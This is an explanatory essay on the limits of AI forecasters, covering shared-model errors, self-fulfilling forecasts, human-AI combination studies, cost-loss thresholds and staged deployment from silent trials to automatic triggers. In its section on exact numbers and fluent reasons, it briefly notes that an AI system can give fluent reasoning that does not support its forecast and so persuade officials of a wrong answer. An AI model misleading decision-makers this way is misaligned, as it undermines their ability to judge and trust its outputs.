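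None of these tools was built on a language model, and each answered only one kind of question. Today's AI forecasters have a record on many subjects, and they can read that a lockdown has ended or that a search engine has changed. Epic's alarm is still a worrying precedent for a commercial AI forecaster, because hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test of the company's claims. With Flu Trends, as with a commercial AI forecaster, the company could change the underlying technology without users noticing. IHME's forecast had the most similar task, predicting a new situation months ahead. People found the faults in all three tools because they could check the forecasts within days or months, but similar faults in a forecast for 2050 could stay hidden for decades.

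### Exact numbers and fluent reasons

IHME's narrow ranges were falsely precise, and so was the forecast of 10 million resistance deaths, which had no range. A group of experts did better in the same spring of 2020, although their central forecasts were also too low. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports five surveys from 16 March to 4 May that asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The combined forecasts ran from 150,000 to more than 250,000, and the recorded number was 336,802. But all five 90% ranges included that number, and in the first survey the experts gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. A hospital manager who took those ranges seriously would have prepared for something much worse than the central forecast, even though the ranges look almost too wide to be useful, with lower ends starting at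 6,000 and upper ends reaching 1.7 million.

AI forecasters can explain their forecasts, which the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes as useful for persuading decision-makers. The explanations could just as easily persuade them of a wrong forecast, since an AI system can write coherent reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. The sources are also hard to check. One forecast about colds took five minutes and cited 212 sources, and a reader who spent one minute on each would need about three and a half hours.

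Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) take a more favourable view in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft study of business forecasts. They argue that an organisation can inspect and debate an AI system's written reasons, which it can't do with an executive's gut feeling. Factual mistakes and misread questions are often visible in those reasons, but it is harder to inspect how the system turns a list of sensible considerations into a forecast of 7% instead of 3% or 15%.

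### The same model everywhere

Most developers build their AI forecasters on language models from the same few companies, so these forecasters may make the same mistakes. In the study by Csaszar and colleagues, several versions of GPT-5 ranked 30 business projects by how much money they would raise. Apart from the smallest version's, the rankings correlated at 0.80 to 0.97 with one another and at about 0.7 with the true ranking. Two forecasters that accurate would correlate at only about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if their errors were independent, so the rest of the agreement comes from shared errors.

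When many countries rely on the same model, they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 30 countries each use a forecast to decide whether to stockpile a reserve antibiotic, and each forecast has a 20% chance of wrongly advising against it. If the errors are independent, about six countries will go without the drug, and they can ask the other 24 for help. If all 30 use one model's forecast, there is an 80% chance that every country has the drug and a 20% chance that none does. The average number of unprepared countries is six in both cases, but only sharing a model creates a serious risk that no country can help.

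When many people use the same model, its forecasts can also become harder to check independently. Preseen's co-founder told The Straits Times that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. If he is right, an AI forecast that matches the market price may only be matching the forecasts of other copies of the same model.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" in 2020 to predictions that influence their own outcomes. A warning about drug resistance is an example. Suppose there is a 60% chance that resistance in a country will pass a dangerous level within ten years if nobody reacts to any forecast. Hospitals and ministries do react, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the risk by half a point:

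actual risk = 60% − 0.5 × published forecast.

If a forecaster publishes 60%, people take action and the risk falls to 30%. If the forecaster then publishes 30%, people relax and the risk rises to 45%. With further updates, the forecast moves to 37.5%, then about 41%, and eventually settles at 40%, the only forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They prove that repeated updating reaches a stable point if the reaction is weak enough. In this example, successive forecasts would move further apart if each percentage point added to the forecast lowered the risk by more than one point.

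The stable forecast of 40% is accurate but leaves the country with a 40% risk, while the exaggerated forecast of 60% cuts the risk to 30%. The 40% forecast is less useful but gets a better expected Brier score, 0.24 compared with 0.30. A forecaster who understood how the country would react could lower the score to 0.239 by publishing 42.5%, although the actual risk would then be about 39%. The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it loses this property when the forecast affects the outcome.

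Forecasts of electricity demand can be self-fulfilling. Suppose companies in a region would buy 120 terawatt-hours in 2035 if they could get them, and the local utility builds exactly enough power stations for the demand it forecasts. If it forecasts 100, it can sell only 100. Every forecast up to 120 comes true, so a perfect score would not measure how well the forecaster understands demand. If the utility forecasts 140, power stations that could supply 20 terawatt-hours will stand idle, and its customers may have to pay for them. The old overestimates of data-centre demand would have been expensive in this way if utilities had built for them.

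Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the field's open problems. One partial solution is to deposit a sealed forecast that nobody acts on and open it once the outcome is known. Another is to publish the forecast in some randomly chosen regions and withhold it in others, which also shows how much publication changed the outcome. Both methods withhold a warning that may be useful from people who could have acted on it, so they are much easier to defend for a forecast of electricity sales than for one of a deadly outbreak.

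### What people already ask

People are already using AI systems to forecast global risks, although these problems remain unsolved. Metaculus's new tool, Autocast, forecasts almost any question a user types in. In late 2026, the writer Richard Hanania tried it in a livestream with Sylvain Chevalier, Metaculus's director of product. They asked about the chance of a war between the United States and China, and whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

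The second question is easy to ask but impossible to score in time. *Human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) had already put a similar question to Metaculus's human forecasters, who gave extinction a 1% chance. They gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If AI killed 80% of humanity, such a fall would be almost certain, so anyone who accepts the 33% figure should give the AI question a lower probability. Comparisons like this can expose absurd answers, but they leave a very wide range of possible ones.

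Metaculus will also publish its AI's forecasts on every question in a contest of about 35, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*. All the questions are due to resolve by the end of 2027, so people will be able to score the forecasts. But if the human entrants can see those forecasts before they answer, the contest will be a poor test of how well people forecast on their own.

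Governments have started using AI forecasters too. Mantic has worked for the British government, but the Straits Times gives no details, so outsiders can't tell whether a forecast influenced any policy. Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for how its industry will be regulated. This use is fairly modest because the company can prepare for several scenarios without relying on any one of them.

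Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that policymakers would be very poorly served by asking a language model what will happen next. His colleague Tess deBlanc-Knowles added that world events often follow no predictable pattern because they depend on human decisions. AI forecasters' record on political questions a few months ahead suggests this is too pessimistic about specialised systems. Brooking's warning is more convincing when applied to vague questions put to an ordinary chatbot, which is how a busy official might well use AI.

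### When people and AI work together

A common proposal is to let AI advise and people decide. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) with 991 members of the public. In November 2023, participants forecast six figures for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights and the exchange rate of the rouble. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to forecast like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a third had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

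Compared with the third group, errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the deliberately bad one. This is odd because the bad assistant's own forecasts were very poor. When asked directly, it was 46% too high on flights, while the good one was 4% too low. Yet people using the bad assistant had smaller errors on flights than those using the good one, so they can't simply have copied its answer. Perhaps talking through a question helps even when the advice is poor. The result also depends heavily on one question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the bad one.

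Schoenegger and colleagues also found no consistent sign that AI advice made people's forecasts so similar that the crowd's combined forecast got worse. But they used only six questions, had no group that worked without any AI, and did not test whether people with an assistant beat the assistant on its own.

Csaszar, of the University of Michigan, and his colleagues looked at the last of these questions. They used 30 technology ventures on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. Twenty language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training ranked the ventures while fundraising was still under way. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's. Combining the two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, so adding the human judgement made the forecast less accurate than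 the model's alone.

Whether a weaker forecaster helps depends on how different its errors are. If two rankings get equal weight, the correlation of the combination with the outcome is roughly

(0.74 + 0.45) ÷ √(2 + 2*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the two rankings. The result of 0.67 implies an *r* of about 0.58, so the best investor mostly agreed with the model and added errors of his or her own. An equally accurate investor with an *r* of 0.2 would have raised the combined correlation to 0.77. Google Flu Trends shows the same effect. It had an average error of 0.49, against 0.31 for a method based on older CDC data, but combining the two cut the error to 0.23.

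The Michigan result has other limits. The researchers combined the rankings afterwards, and nobody worked with a model. The gap between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People learned which model was best only when the fundraising ended. In a second round with 26 ventures, the best models stayed near the top, but the order changed considerably.

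The managers also looked much better on a different measure. Their combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the outcome, but its top five ventures raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. Most of the money went to a few ventures, and the managers' mistakes were mainly in ranking the others. Forecasting disasters is similar, since spotting the one severe epidemic matters far more than ranking the mild ones correctly.

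The two studies are compatible, since one found that AI advice improved ordinary people's forecasts and the other that a human ranking didn't improve a strong AI system's forecast. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that in cases like theirs, people are most useful before and after the forecast, when they choose the question, gather the information and act on the answer. The assistant's design may also matter, because in an experiment they cite, it determined whether users evaluated the advice critically or just accepted it.

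### What waiting costs

A health ministry that waits for a 25-year record will write 25 annual budgets in the meantime, each based on some forecast of resistance, even if only the assumption that next year will be like this one. An AI forecaster is therefore useful if it is better than what the ministry uses now, even if it isn't good. Telling the Future adds that decision-makers need to compare many alternatives and understand what would make each outcome more likely, which is rarely practical with a human panel.

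The argument for early use is strong for forecasts up to a year or so ahead, where AI forecasters have a record to compare with the alternatives. For 2050, nobody knows whether an AI forecast is better than extending the trend, and a bad forecast can be worse than admitting ignorance if it makes people more confident. But if official use were banned, officials might ask a chatbot privately, leaving no record of the forecast to score.

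COVID-19 forecasting in the US was a compromise between early use and delay, because it gave the public forecasts during the emergency and left researchers a record they could score afterwards. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the CDC and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020. They added forecasts of cases in July, and a combined version appeared on the CDC's website on 6 August.

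### When a wrong forecast matters

A simple rule from weather forecasting shows what an error costs. Suppose a region can spend £5 million on isolation rooms, and that these would prevent a loss of £100 million if an outbreak of a resistant microbe occurs. Without the rooms, the expected loss is the probability of an outbreak times £100 million. It is therefore worth acting when

probability > cost of acting ÷ avoidable loss = 5 ÷ 100 = 5%.

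If the forecast is 2%, the region won't build the rooms. But if the true risk is 10%, its expected loss is £10 million, when it could have spent £5 million on the rooms. The wrong forecast therefore costs it £5 million on average. The next table compares this with some other errors.

| Forecast | True risk | Decision | Expected cost | Cost with the true risk known | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
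| 2% | 10% | Don't build | £10 million | £5 million | £5 million |
| 10% | 2% | Build | £5 million | £2 million | £3 million |
| 2% | 4% | Don't build | £4 million | £4 million | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | Build | £5 million | £5 million | 0 |

The forecast of 40% has the largest error in percentage points but does no damage, because it is on the same side of the threshold as the true risk. A user should therefore work out the threshold first and then ask whether the forecast could plausibly be on the wrong side of it. For example, FutureSearch's tool never gives a probability below 3% on yes-or-no questions, so a user with a threshold of 2% would act every time.

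The same calculation can include doubt about the forecaster. Suppose the region thinks the true risk is either 2%, as forecast, or 10%. The weighted average of the two reaches 5% when the region gives the higher figure a 37.5% chance. It should build the rooms if it gives that figure a greater chance, and otherwise follow the forecast and not build them.

For global risks, the avoidable loss may be harder to estimate than the probability. If the rooms might prevent a loss of between £50 million and £200 million, the threshold for acting lies between 2.5% and 10%. If the true risk is 6%, a more accurate forecast wouldn't settle the decision, and the region would do better to find out how much good the rooms would do. The rule also assumes that losing £100 million is twenty times as bad as losing £5 million, which is reasonable for a budget but not for a catastrophe from which a country might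 never recover.

### From silent trial to automatic trigger

Users can also limit the damage by giving a forecaster influence gradually.

| Form of use | Who acts on the forecast | Main cost if it goes wrong | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody | People miss good warnings during the trial | A clear question and resolution rule |
| Advice beside a baseline | A person who also sees "no change", the trend and any official projection | The person follows bad advice | A lead over the baseline on similar questions, or a decision that is easy to reverse |
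| Automatic trigger | A fixed rule that releases money or sounds an alarm | The same error repeats until someone notices | The full checklist at the relevant horizon, and a person who can switch it off |

In a silent trial, the system makes real forecasts that only the examiners see, so nobody else can react to them and change the outcomes. Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how likely the system is to do harm. For example, an AI forecaster might have an 80% chance of saving a ministry £1 million a year and a 20% chance of costing it £6 million a year, and the ministry might be unable to tell which from everyday use. If the ministry starts using it at once, it can expect to lose £0.4 million a year (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6). A one-year trial that shows whether the system helps avoids this loss. The ministry will then use the system only if it helps, so the system is worth £0.8 million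 a year on average after the trial.

If the chance of a benefit is 95%, delaying use for a trial costs the ministry the £0.65 million it could expect to gain in the first year. After the trial, it gains £0.95 million a year instead of £0.65 million, so the trial takes a little over two years of use to pay for itself. That is still worthwhile for a system that the ministry will use for a decade, but not in an emergency.

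At the advice stage, the user should see the forecaster's past errors as well as its forecast. *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* describes a website that did this for COVID-19 models. In its example, a policymaker finds that the best model for the region predicts falling deaths by March 2021 but has predicted too few deaths for the past four months, and concludes that deaths may not fall as much as predicted. This is a sensible warning, but past bias is an unreliable guide to future bias, as the attempts to correct American energy projections showed. It would also help if officials wrote down their own estimates before they saw the AI's, so that the ministry could later check whether the advice had improved their judgement or replaced it.

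Epic's alarm was an automatic trigger, since a high enough score produced an alert without anyone deciding to send it. Hospitals were well placed to run a silent trial first, because they see thousands of patients and learn within days who has sepsis. An AI forecaster of monthly hospital admissions or next week's electricity demand could be validated for the same kind of role in a year or two. This isn't possible for a system that forecasts 2050, because even a long trial would end before any of the outcomes were known.

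For such distant questions, people can split the decision into steps instead. A utility that gets a high forecast of demand for 2050 can secure land and a grid connection now and order the turbines later. A health ministry can pay for more laboratory testing, which is useful under almost any forecast and produces data that are missing today. It can then commit to reviewing its plans if resistance in *E. coli* passes a chosen level by 2030. The forecast for 2050 would influence the cheap first step, while the later, expensive steps would depend on measurements.
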